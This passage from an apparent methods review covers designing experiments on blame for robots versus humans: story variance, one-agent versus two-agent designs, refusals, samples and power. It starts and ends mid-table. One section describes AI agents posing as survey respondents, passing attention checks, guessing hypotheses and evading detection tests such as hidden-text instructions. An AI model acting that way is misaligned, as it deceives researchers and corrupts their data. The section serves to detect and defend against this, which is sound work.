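| 4 | 0.15 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 16% | 27% |
| 16 | 0.075 | 9% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.06 | 5% | 9% |

With a limited number of participants, there is a second source of error. If *N* people each read one story, with half of them reading about each agent and the stories divided equally among them, the variance of the estimated average effect is approximately

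τ²/*J* + 4/*N*

Recruiting more people reduces only the second term. The standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.30 with one story and 4,000 participants, but 0.14 with ten stories and 400 participants. The second study is therefore more than twice as precise about stories in general.

The usual confidence interval leaves out the first term. Suppose a study with one story and 400 participants finds an effect of 0.3, with a usual interval from 0.1 to 0.5. That is clear evidence of harsher judgment in the story tested. But if τ is 0.3, the interval for stories in general should run from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes zero. A researcher with only one story can't estimate τ, because that requires comparing stories.

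The experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues show the limits of adding participants. They recruited thousands of people and repeated their main result in three languages, but nearly all the experiments use the same comatose patient. The other patient, who asks for help to die, appears in only one. The evidence is therefore strong for the coma story but much weaker for medical decisions in general. Sundvall and colleagues also relied on one boating accident. They combined their experiments with a statistical method that estimates the effect in their own studies, and they acknowledged that generalising more widely was not its main purpose.

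### Building and analysing a set of stories

Dawtry and Callan's design is worth copying, although they compared an "autonomous robot" with a "machine" rather than with a human. They wrote 24 accident stories in settings such as factories and hospitals, with a version of each story for each label. In their first study, each of 145 participants read eight different stories, four about robots and four about machines. Participants blamed the robots 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43). In a second study with 143 people, the difference was 0.35 points.

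The analysis used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect while allowing participants and stories to differ. In simplified form, the model for one rating is

rating = baseline + story + participant + (μ + story's deviation) × agent + error

The "story" term allows some accidents to attract more blame than others, whichever label they carry. The story's deviation, whose standard deviation is τ, allows the agent effect to vary between stories, which software calls a random slope for agent by story. A researcher who includes only the "story" term is assuming that the agent effect is the same in every story, and the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. Dawtry and Callan also included a random slope by participant, because each person had judged both labels.

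The number of stories limited the studies' precision. The first study produced well over 1,000 ratings, but its test of blame had only about 21 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the test), which is close to the number of stories.

A researcher can also get a rough estimate of τ by hand. The observed effects vary across stories partly because the true effects differ and partly because each story has a limited number of readers. Subtracting the second source leaves the scenario variance:

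τ² ≈ variance of the observed effects − average sampling variance

Suppose ten stories have 80 readers each, and the variance of their observed effects is 0.14. The sampling variance for each is about 4/80 = 0.05, so the variance of the true effects across stories (τ²) is about 0.09, and their standard deviation (τ) is about 0.3. With only ten stories this estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with values of τ from about 0.13 to 0.65. It is still worth reporting because it helps readers judge whether a later study with a different story is likely to find a similar result.

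The formulas assume that the stories are independent draws from a defined population, such as "decisions by doctors about treatment". Ten versions of the runaway train aren't independent, so they count as closer to one story than to ten. Researchers also tend to choose stories because they are dramatic or because a pilot study produced a large effect, and averaging can't remove that bias. One remedy is to choose stories at random from a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose, such as a list of incident reports or court cases.

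Maninger and Shank came close to this by starting from 90 violations that other psychologists had already tested. They had to leave out stories that made no sense for a machine, such as one in which a boy laughs at his brother for being dumped by his girlfriend. Some such selection is unavoidable, and it limits the conclusions to acts that both a human and a machine could plausibly commit. The researcher should write down the reasons for leaving out stories before seeing any results.

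A varied set of stories also lets a researcher investigate why the agent effect changes. If the effect is larger when the agent acts than when it holds back, that difference accounts for part of τ². But stories in which agents act may also be more violent or involve more victims, so it is better to write both endings for every story and assign them at random, as Laakasuo and colleagues did for their comatose patient. Testing whether the ending changes the agent effect takes far more participants than estimating the average effect, so a researcher can usually vary only one or two such features.

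## Showing each participant one agent or both

A participant can judge the repairman, the repair robot, or both. Most researchers in this field use a between-subjects design, so the people who rate the robot never read about the repairman. This prevents participants from adjusting their rating of one agent to match their rating of the other, but it also leaves each group to decide for itself what counts as a lot of blame.

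Suppose one group rates how tall a 160 cm 12-year-old is, and another group rates how tall a 170 cm man is. The child will probably get the higher rating, because people compare children with children and men with men. Participants who see only one agent may likewise judge a robot by what they expect of robots and a repairman by what they expect of people. The two agents could therefore get equal ratings even though participants held them to different standards.

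People who rate both agents are more likely to apply one standard. This within-subjects design also needs fewer participants. If *N* people take part and ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the estimated agent effect is

- 4σ²/*N* if each person rates one agent
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*N* if each person rates both

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the between-subjects design needs four times as many people for the same precision.

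Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives this efficiency as a general reason to prefer such designs, but warns of practice effects, carry-over from one judgment to the next, and sensitization, in which participants notice what the researcher is varying. Sensitization is a particular problem here because anyone who reads about the same accident twice, once with a man and once with a robot, can guess the purpose of the study. Participants who suspect a test of prejudice may give equal ratings to seem fair, while others may supply the difference they think the researcher wants. Greenwald adds that the single version each person sees in a between-subjects design is also a context.

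A between-subjects study therefore estimates how people react to one agent when they have no other to compare it with, as when someone reads a news report about a robot. A within-subjects study estimates how people judge the agents after comparing them, as a committee would when deciding whether to replace drivers with software.

### When 9 is larger than 221

In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum warned about comparing ratings from separate groups. Each participant in his experiment rated the size of one number on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The average rating was higher for 9 than for 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compare 9 with small numbers, so it seems large, and compare 221 with other three-digit numbers, so it seems small.

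In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and got the same result, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But more than half of those who rated 9 had answered "9", apparently confusing the number with the rating. The result reversed on a slider without numbers, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221, and also on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

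The famous example is therefore mostly a product of its answer scale, but Leong and colleagues found other examples that support Birnbaum's general warning. On the slider, people rated −2 as larger than 2 (averages of 2.37 and 1.58, *d* = 0.68), presumably because −2 makes people think of negative numbers. They also rated 9 as larger than 009, though by less (*d* = 0.30). Changing the answer format can't fix this, because people get their comparison from the item itself, and they may do the same with "robot".

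### What dictionaries can tell us about robots

Hsee (1996) asked participants to value second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The undamaged dictionary got the higher value when each participant saw only one, but the larger one did when participants saw both. People can judge a torn cover on its own, but as Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains, most have no idea how many entries a good dictionary has, so the number means little until they see a second dictionary.

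Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many such reversals between "separate evaluation" and "joint evaluation". Their explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that facts that are hard to judge alone count for more when people can compare.

This is good reason to expect that an agent effect might depend on the design, but it doesn't show in which direction. A robot's error rate may be as hard to judge alone as a dictionary's number of entries. If so, seeing a human's error rate next to it could widen the gap in blame. But seeing both agents could also make people notice that each did the same thing, which could shrink the gap.

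The examples with numbers are also only an analogy, because they have a right answer. Everyone knows that 2 is larger than −2, so the separate ratings must be misleading. There is no such fact about whether a robot deserves less blame than a repairman. People can reasonably expect more of a surgeon than of a passer-by giving first aid, and they might also sincerely hold a machine to a different standard. If so, a direct comparison could pressure them into hiding a real opinion.

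### The trolley and the footbridge

Readers can easily misinterpret the design of *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. In the first of its three experiments, 195 students read about a railway worker or an AI program that could divert a trolley from five people onto one. Each student read that the agent either diverted the trolley or did not. The students blamed the AI 12.3 points more than the worker on a 100-point scale and rated its behaviour 8.6 points less moral, whether or not it diverted the trolley.

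In the second experiment, 194 other students read the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. This time, students rated pushing as worse than not pushing on all four measures, and their ratings of the human and the AI did not differ significantly on any of them.

The researchers suggest that pushing someone provokes a strong emotion that draws attention to the act, while the calmer trolley story leaves people free to think about who is deciding. They call this speculation, and they didn't measure emotions. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023) also provides some evidence that the agent can matter in the footbridge case. Its participants had similar expectations of humans and robots in the trolley case, but in the footbridge case, fewer thought a human should act than thought a robot should.

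In the third experiment, 236 students read both dilemmas. Each student read about either a human or an AI, and that agent either acted in both stories or held back in both. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* calls this a within-subjects experiment in places, but only the dilemma varied within persons, so no student compared a human with an AI. The table shows how many points worse, out of 100, the AI's ratings were than the human's in the trolley story.

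| Measure | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 12.3 (p = 0.001) | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Morality | 8.6 (p = 0.033) | 5.2 (not significant) |
| Permissibility | 2.6 (p = 0.518) | 8.6 (p = 0.010) |
| Wrongness | 4.5 (p = 0.268) | 0.7 (not significant) |

The agent effect stopped being significant on two measures and became significant on one. No participant saw both agents, so that can't explain the changes, but chance could. The largest change was an 8.8-point drop in the blame gap, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 1 point to a drop of 19 (p = 0.09).

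The first story a participant reads may also affect how they judge the second. In a published reply to a reviewer of *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers suspect that students who read the footbridge story first then paid more attention to the agent's action in the trolley story. Half the students read the footbridge story first and half read the trolley story first, which balances any such influence across the groups but doesn't remove it.

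If the footbridge story caused the change, the students who read the trolley story first should still blame the AI about 12 points more, because they in effect repeated the first experiment. The researchers could check this, but the paper doesn't report results by order. With only about 59 such students per agent, the estimate would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the check might still be inconclusive.

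A mixed design can still be a good choice. In the first experiment of *Humans, machines, and double standards* (2023), 360 people each rated 24 road accidents in which a car killed either the person inside it or one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant saw only human drivers or only autonomous vehicles. People rated the human drivers' actions as more justifiable, whichever action the driver chose. Everyone saw the same range of outcomes, which gave both groups a common idea of how bad an accident could be. The researchers also got many ratings per person without revealing the comparison between agents, although each group could still have judged its kind of driver by a different standard.

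### Studies in which people judged both

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, showed each participant both agents. In two experiments with about 200 people each, participants judged eight bail cases based on real defendants in Florida. A human judge handled four cases and an AI program handled the other four. Both agents gave advice in one experiment and made the decisions in the other. The researchers balanced the cases for whether the advice or decision was to grant bail and whether the defendant later reoffended.

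Participants blamed the human and the AI about equally. But they agreed more strongly that the human had the authority and skills for the job and an obligation to do it properly, with gaps of at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. A general wish to look consistent should have evened out those ratings too, so it probably doesn't fully explain the equal blame. Participants could still have felt that fairness required them to equalize blame in particular.

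All participants in these experiments read at the start that the court was alternating between the AI and a human, so even their first judgment was not a separate evaluation. Analysing that judgment alone wouldn't make the experiment a between-subjects study.

A small Malaysian study found a large difference with the same kind of design. Abd Ghaffar@Mohd Zain and Khairudin (2024), in *Kesan Identiti Pelaku (Manusia atau AI) dan Sikap terhadap AI dalam Psikologi*, had 50 students read ten stories of human misconduct and ten of AI misconduct. Half read the human stories first, and everyone took a ten-minute break between the two sets. On five-point scales, the students blamed humans more (3.78 vs 3.08) and rated their behaviour more wrong (3.91 vs 3.41). They rated human and AI behaviour almost equally permissible.

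The students knew the aim of the study beforehand and had just answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, so some may have rated the agents differently because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The p-values are hard to interpret because the analysis treated the 1,000 ratings as if 1,000 people had each given one. This loses the precision gained from comparing each student with themselves, and it ignores that the agent effect may differ between students and between stories.

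Maninger and Shank's between-subjects study of everyday violations, which also used five-point scales, offers a rough comparison. Its gap in blame between the agents was over twice as large as in the Malaysian study, but its gap in wrongness was less than a third as large. If the only effect of seeing both agents were to make people treat them more alike, both gaps should have been smaller in the Malaysian study. The studies also differ in stories, countries and sample sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

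Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) report two larger online studies of human and artificial agents, one with 491 people and four life-or-death dilemmas, the other with 490 people and four dilemmas with less serious consequences. On average, participants blamed the humans more but also trusted them more. Agreement with the agent's choice was the strongest predictor of both blame and trust. The abstract doesn't specify whether each participant judged both kinds of agent, so we can't use the results as evidence of whether either design affects judgments.

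No study appears to have given people the same stories about AI and randomly assigned them to judge either one agent or both, so nobody knows how much of the conflict between published results comes from this design choice. The experiment would be easy to run by adapting the design of Hsee's dictionary study. One group would judge the human, another would judge the robot, and a third would judge both on the same screen.

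### Using the first judgment and then both

A researcher who can't run three groups can get much of the same information from two. Each participant is randomly assigned to a group, and the two groups judge the same two agents in opposite orders. Participants make their first judgment before seeing the second agent, so the first judgments alone form a between-subjects study. Adding the second judgments gives a within-subjects study of the same people.

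Suppose 400 people rate blame from 0 to 100. The ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and each person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5.

| Order (200 people each) | First rating | Second rating | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then robot | Human: 50 | Robot: 48 | 49 |
| Robot, then human | Robot: 40 | Human: 42 | 41 |

In the first ratings, the robot gets 10 points less blame than the human (95% confidence interval: 5 to 15 points less). When the researcher compares each person's two ratings, the robot gets only 2 points less (95% confidence interval: 4.5 points less to 0.5 points more). A researcher who ran only the first analysis would report that people are lenient toward robots, and one who ran only the second would report no significant difference.

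The two estimates differ by 8 points, as do the two averages in the last column (49 − 41). The researcher can therefore test whether the design matters by comparing the average ratings of the two order groups. Here the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In this example, people stayed close to their first answer. They may have decided on reflection that the two agents deserve similar blame, or they may just have wanted to seem consistent. Asking them to explain their second rating could help show which. If the second ratings had instead been 40 for the robot and 50 for the human, both analyses would have given a gap of 10 points, and the choice of design wouldn't have mattered. If they had been 30 for the robot and 60 for the human, comparing the agents would have doubled the gap to 20.

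Second ratings can also change because people are tired or have got used to the scale. To separate this from the effect of seeing the other agent, the researcher can use two different stories and independently randomise the agent in each. Some people will then read about two humans or two robots. If ratings of the robot in the second story are the same whether the first story had a human or a robot, reading about a human first isn't changing them.

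The method works only if participants make their first judgment without knowing about the second agent. The instructions shouldn't mention the other agent, questions about attitudes to AI should come at the end, and the survey shouldn't let people go back and change their first answer. The second rating adds information but doesn't reduce the number of participants needed, because the first-judgment analysis requires as many as an ordinary between-subjects study.

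The researcher should choose the main analysis before collecting data, based on whether the question is about people who meet one agent or people who compare two. It is risky to choose afterwards based on whether order made a significant difference, because a small study can easily miss a real effect of order. The paper should report the results of both analyses.

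## Choosing the participants

Random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but not the participants of different studies. Some differences between samples don't change the agent effect. If one sample blames both the human and the robot 10 points more, the extra points cancel when the researcher subtracts the human's average from the robot's. The effect changes only if the samples differ in how they judge robots relative to humans, or in how willing they are to judge robots at all.

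### Japan, the United States and Germany

Komatsu and colleagues predicted that Japanese participants would be readier than Americans to treat a robot as a target of moral judgment, and more willing to let a robot than a human make the sacrifice. They predicted no cultural difference in the extra blame for a robot's inaction, because they think people everywhere assign blame in much the same way.

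In their first experiment, 503 users of a Japanese crowdsourcing service judged a translation of the mine train story. They gave the robot 30.4 points of blame for leaving the train alone and the human 22.0 (*d* = 0.30). They blamed the two about equally for switching it. The second experiment compared 811 Japanese students with 518 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. This time the agent could save the four miners only by opening a chute, which would drop a fifth man onto the tracks.

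The table sets the second experiment beside the war crime study by Kneer and Christen.

| Finding | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to judge the robot | 25.1% | 18.7% | – |
| Called the sacrifice permissible, robot minus human | −2 points | +11 points | – |
| Extra blame for the robot's inaction | *d* = 0.24 | *d* = 0.42 | – |
| AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | *d* = 0.62 | *d* = 0.80 | *d* = 1.22 |
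| General more responsible if he sent the AI | *d* = 0.58 | *d* = 0.70 | *d* = 0.73 |

The blame asymmetry for inaction had the same direction in Japan and the US, although the American result was not significant on its own. Komatsu and colleagues call the two patterns parallel because they found no significant difference between the countries. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 0.2 standard deviations smaller in Japan to 0.5 larger, so the effect could still be a good deal stronger in Japan.

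Japanese participants were more willing to judge robots in the first experiment too, where 16.3% refused, compared with 32% in earlier American studies. The difference in norms is less certain. It was barely significant in the second experiment (p = 0.04) and small in the first, where Japanese participants favoured the robot's sacrifice by 10 points, compared with 8 for American participants in 2015.

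The second experiment compared Japanese students, whose average age was 21, with American crowdworkers, whose average age was 37, so either age or country could explain its results. Age is a somewhat less likely explanation, because the Japanese participants in the first experiment averaged 46 and refused about as often as the students did. Kneer and Christen avoided this problem by recruiting crowdworkers of similar ages in all three countries.

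They also asked about the general who had sent the aircraft. In every country, participants held him more responsible when the pilot was an AI, and the combined responsibility of general and pilot stayed about the same. Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible even for the human pilot's crime, while Americans and Germans clearly did so only for the AI's.

As Kneer and Christen point out, all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the world.

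### People who refuse to judge a robot

National differences in refusal matter because how a researcher treats refusals can determine the direction of the agent effect. Suppose 100 people read about a human and give him 40 points of blame on average. Another 100 read about a robot, and 70 of them accept it as a target of blame and give it 50 points on average. The other 30 write that blaming a machine makes no sense and leave the slider at 20 on average.

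| What the researcher does with the 30 | Robot | Human | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 50 | 40 | Robot blamed more |
| Keeps their slider ratings | 41 | 40 | Almost no difference |
| Scores them as zero | 35 | 40 | Robot blamed less |

If the researcher scores refusals as zero, the robot's average falls below the human's once more than 20% refuse. In the chute experiment, the Japanese refusal rate was just below 20% and the American rate just above it. Two countries could therefore appear to disagree about robots even if the participants willing to judge a robot gave the same ratings in both.

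Dropping the refusers shows how people who think robots can deserve blame judge them. Scoring the refusers as zero shows how much blame a robot would get from everybody, assuming that refusing means assigning none. A paper should report both results, along with the share who refused.

Komatsu and colleagues dropped 74 Japanese and 77 American participants from the robot groups of the chute experiment for rejecting the idea that a robot can be held responsible. They dropped nobody from the human groups for a similar refusal. Kneer and Christen do not list refusal among their reasons for excluding people, so participants who thought it absurd to hold an AI responsible could stay in the data, presumably with ratings near the bottom of the scale. If 20% of participants chose 1 out of 7 and the rest averaged 5, the refusals would lower the AI's average by 0.8 points. Such answers may explain some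 of the leniency toward the AI pilot, but not all participants can have felt this way, because the AI's average was above the midpoint in the US and Germany.

It is also unclear who counts as refusing. Komatsu and colleagues searched participants' written explanations for key phrases and checked the results by hand. They counted people who called the agent "just a robot" and people who shifted the blame to its designers. Participants who blame the designers have arguably answered the question by saying that the robot deserves little blame, so excluding them removes genuine low ratings.

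Norm questions largely avoid the problem. In the chute experiment, 4.6% of those who read about a robot rejected it as a target of judgment when explaining their answers about what was permissible, compared with 18.2% when explaining their answers about blame. An exclusion rule that reverses a blame result may therefore hardly affect a norm result from the same people.

Dropping refusers from only one group can also create an agent effect. In the example, suppose that people who refuse to blame robots are lenient toward everyone. The 30% of the human group who would refuse to blame a robot give the human an average of 19 points, and the other 70% give him 49, for an overall average of 40. Among people willing to blame a robot, the robot then gets 50 points and the human 49, so nearly all of the 10-point gap came from removing lenient people from the robot group alone.

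The solution is to ask all participants, whichever agent they will read about, whether a robot can ever deserve blame. The researcher can then compare people who gave the same answer across the two groups. The question has to come before the story, ideally in a separate survey some days earlier so that it doesn't give away the purpose of the study. In the main survey, a separate option for "a robot can't deserve blame" beside the slider saves the researcher from guessing what a zero means.

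### Students, crowdworkers and quota samples

Many experiments use whoever is easiest to recruit. The first trolley experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* used undergraduates with an average age of 19, who took part for course credit. Other researchers pay crowdworkers, or set quotas so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and sex.

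Demographic quotas don't make a sample representative in other ways. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same survey about AI to two groups of Americans in late 2024. One group, of 1,099 people, came from survey panels and closely matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other, of 1,510, was recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website popular with psychologists. The groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. With samples this large, even small differences are statistically significant, but some were not small. For example, 64% of the Prolific group had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel group.

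The Prolific group also showed less moral concern for AI. Measured differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap. A researcher therefore can't make a Prolific sample nationally representative by giving more weight to participants who rarely use AI.

These are differences in attitudes, and they matter less for an experiment that compares two randomly assigned groups. Suppose robots get 5 points more blame than humans from people who have talked with an AI, and 15 points more from people who haven't. The average agent effect would be

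- 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 15 = 8.6 points on Prolific
- 0.29 × 5 + 0.71 × 15 = 12.1 points in the panel

The two samples would differ by only 3.5 points, even though the effect is three times as large in one kind of person. A convenience sample is therefore more useful for testing whether an agent effect exists than for estimating what percentage of the public would approve of a robot's decision. It can still mislead if it contains almost nobody from a group that judges robots the opposite way.

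Researchers also lose participants to quality checks. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered the first main question in under 15 seconds or were not native speakers. Excluding careless readers is sensible, but if the robot story is stranger or harder to follow, a check after it may remove different kinds of people from the two groups. Putting the check before the story is safer.

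### Answers written by AI

Researchers designed attention checks to catch careless people and crude automated programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a far more capable program around OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program answers as a person with a particular age, income and education, stores its earlier answers, and types one key at a time, with errors. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also read a vignette and answer questions about the details, so asking participants whether the agent was a human or a robot would not expose it. More worryingly for experiments, it could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it.

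In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They distinguish both from the more ordinary case of a person asking a chatbot for help with a written answer. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Estimates of how often AI completes surveys vary by platform and by method. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't shared its detection tool.

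Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents but few people. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five was 2.4% in person, 6% on Prolific and 41% on MTurk, with five other platforms in between. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. The platform samples were also small, and the 6% on Prolific was 12 of 200 respondents.

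Komatsu and colleagues recruited their American participants on MTurk, as did Kneer and Christen. Komatsu and colleagues published their data before there were AI agents that could take surveys, but a researcher who repeated their experiment on MTurk now might get a different kind of participant, or even AI agents instead of people. MTurk also stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

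AI-written answers can shrink or inflate the measured effect, as well as add noise. Suppose people blame a robot 10 points more than a human, and AI agents complete 41% of the surveys. If the AI agents' answers blame robots and humans equally, the effect shrinks to 5.9 points. If their answers blame robots 30 points more because the hypothesis can be guessed from the survey, the effect grows to 18.2 points. If their answers blame robots 15 points less, the effect disappears. If AI agents complete only 6% of the surveys, the same three assumptions give effects of 9.4, 11.2 and 8.5 points. Language models can also rate artificial agents and humans differently, as Chu, Liu and colleagues found when the models showed a bias against driverless cars.

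Zhang and colleagues found that the most effective test was recording how participants type, because agents type unusually fast or evenly, or paste whole answers. Instructions in transparent text, which programs read but people don't see, also worked. These tests caught every autonomous agent whose designer didn't know about them. An agent whose designer knew all the tests evaded the four it tried to, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Researchers should therefore use several tests and change them between studies.

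Older safeguards are less reliable. The review *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* lists reCAPTCHA (the "I'm not a robot" box) and checks for unusual response times among the techniques that no longer work. Timing checks can also flag real people. One research team inferred from response times that there were bots on Prolific. It later conceded, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that these patterns don't establish that bots were present, though it still considers online studies vulnerable.

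None of this stops a real person from pasting in a chatbot's answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. An earlier version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), adds that only 0.2% of participants in the main study failed its reCAPTCHA checks. Some of the copying may have been innocent, but the two figures show that such a check reveals little about where an answer came from.

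This problem especially affects studies of robots because researchers often identify refusals from written explanations. If a participant uses a chatbot to explain why a robot deserves blame, it might well answer that machines lack moral agency, and the researcher would then drop someone who had no objection to blaming robots. A multiple-choice question about refusal reduces that risk.

### When the public changes

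An experiment from 2015 and one from 2026 may produce different results even if they use the same story and recruit in the same way. Participants in 2015 had to imagine a repair robot that could reason about a runaway train, and few of them would have talked with a machine that seemed able to reason at all. Participants today may think of a chatbot they used recently.

The best evidence of changing attitudes comes from surveys that repeat the same questions. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that Americans' perception of minds in AI and their moral concern for it increased significantly between 2021 and 2023. Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in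 2024.

The 2024 figure comes from the panel group in the comparison with Prolific. Among Prolific participants, support was 57%. A researcher who compared the 2021 panel with the 2024 Prolific participants would have concluded that opinion had hardly changed. Switching recruitment methods between surveys can hide a real change in public opinion or make it look as if one occurred.

The published AIMS results don't show whether the agent effect has changed, because they don't compare judgments of a human and a machine that do the same thing. Chen and Xie found in August 2025 that people's knowledge of AI didn't alter the effect of mentioning a robot's engineers. This doesn't establish that growing familiarity makes little difference, because if news coverage has changed everyone's idea of AI, including that of people who never use it, a comparison within one month can't detect the change.

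When a new study fails to find an old effect, the ratings of the human can help show why. If the public has changed its mind about machines, the robot's ratings should move and the human's should stay roughly the same. In the 2015 mine train experiment, participants gave the robot 29 points of blame for inaction and the repairman 12. New ratings of 14 for the robot and 12 for the repairman would be consistent with a changed view of robots. Ratings of 29 for both would suggest that something else had changed, such as the wording or the kind of participants.

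Permissibility judgments are a real example. In Komatsu and colleagues' reanalysis of the first 2015 experiment, 73.5% of participants judged it permissible for the robot to switch the train, and 65.4% judged it permissible for the repairman. Ten years later, Chen and Xie's figure was 71.1% for both. The gap disappeared mainly because approval of the human rose, which a new view of robots wouldn't explain. There may also have been no real gap in the first place. With only 127 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the original difference runs from about 8 points lower for the robot to 24 points higher. And according to Komatsu and colleagues, Scheutz and Malle had already found no difference in American replications before ChatGPT existed.

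Chance variation can easily look like a real change, as the results for the chute story show. In 2016, American participants blamed the robot more for inaction, with a *d* of 0.43. In the 2021 paper, the American figure was 0.24 and no longer significant. Its confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.5, which includes the earlier result, though many researchers would call this a failed replication.

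Researchers would have to repeat the original story, with both agents and the original wording, on the same kind of sample every year or two to detect a real change. If the first result was a fluke, the gap between the agents' ratings should be close to zero from the first large repetition onward, whereas the robot's ratings should drift over several rounds if the public is changing. Each round could also randomly describe the agent as a "repair robot" or an "AI system" to check whether people's responses to the two terms are diverging.

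It would also help to know what readers pictured. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants in the robot groups six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. Every Japanese participant and 90.3% of the Americans chose a picture, and the Japanese chose machine-like robots more often. Repeating the question with the same pictures would show whether people who read "repair robot" still imagine the same kind of machine.

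## Setting the sample size and combining studies

Chance alone can make two identical experiments disagree. How often this happens depends largely on how many people read each version of the story.

### Margins of error in published studies

Suppose 70% of people would approve of a decision whichever agent made it. If *n* people read about each agent, the observed difference between the two percentages has a margin of error (half the width of its 95% confidence interval) of

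1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*)

That margin is about 8 percentage points with 250 people per group and about 20 points with 40. For ratings on a scale, the margin is 1.96 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The table shows both margins at the sample sizes of some earlier studies, assuming equal numbers of participants per version.

| Study | People per version | Margin for percentages | Margin for ratings (standard deviations) |
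|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | 40 | 20 points | 0.44 |
| Stuart and Kneer | 43 | 19 points | 0.42 |
| Kneer and Christen, US sample | 51 | 18 points | 0.39 |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, first study | 157 | 10 points | 0.22 |
| Chen and Xie | 250 | 8 points | 0.18 |

Many agent effects are smaller than the margins in the first three rows, including both differences in blame in the first drone-strike study.

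A study's power is its chance of getting a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. If the true agent effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a study with 40 people per agent has 27% power. If two such studies are run, there is a 39% chance that exactly one will find a significant effect. With 250 people per agent, power rises to 92% and that chance falls to 15%.

### Why interactions need more people

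Many of the field's hypotheses are about interactions, such as the claim that people blame a robot more than a human for inaction but not for action. The usual test is a two-by-two design, as in the mine train experiments, with two agents, two choices and *n* readers for each of the four versions. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average rating for each version has a variance of σ²/*n*.

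The researcher can combine the four averages in two ways:

- The agent main effect is the average of the robot's two versions minus the average of the human's two. Its standard error is σ/√*n*.
- The interaction is the gap between robot and human for inaction minus the gap for action. Its standard error is 2σ/√*n*.

The main effect has a smaller standard error than the interaction because each of the four averages has a weight of one half in the main effect and one in the interaction.

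For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes (2.8/0.3)², or about 88 people per version. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many, about 349 per version and 1,396 across all four versions. The number also depends on the kind of interaction the researcher expects.

| Expected pattern | Gap for action | Gap for inaction | Interaction | People per version |
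|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap reverses | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 88 |
| Gap only for inaction | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 349 |
| Gap half as large for action | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1,396 |

A complete reversal of an effect is as easy to detect as an ordinary main effect. But it takes thousands of people to detect that an effect has weakened, for example that describing the robot's competence halves the agent effect. With 40 people per version, as in the 2015 mine train experiments, a study has 80% power only for interactions of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

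### Exaggerated and reversed effects

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed that researchers calculate two further risks. A type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, and a type M error is one with the wrong magnitude, usually too large. The table gives both for a comparison of two groups.

| True effect | People per group | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of significant results |
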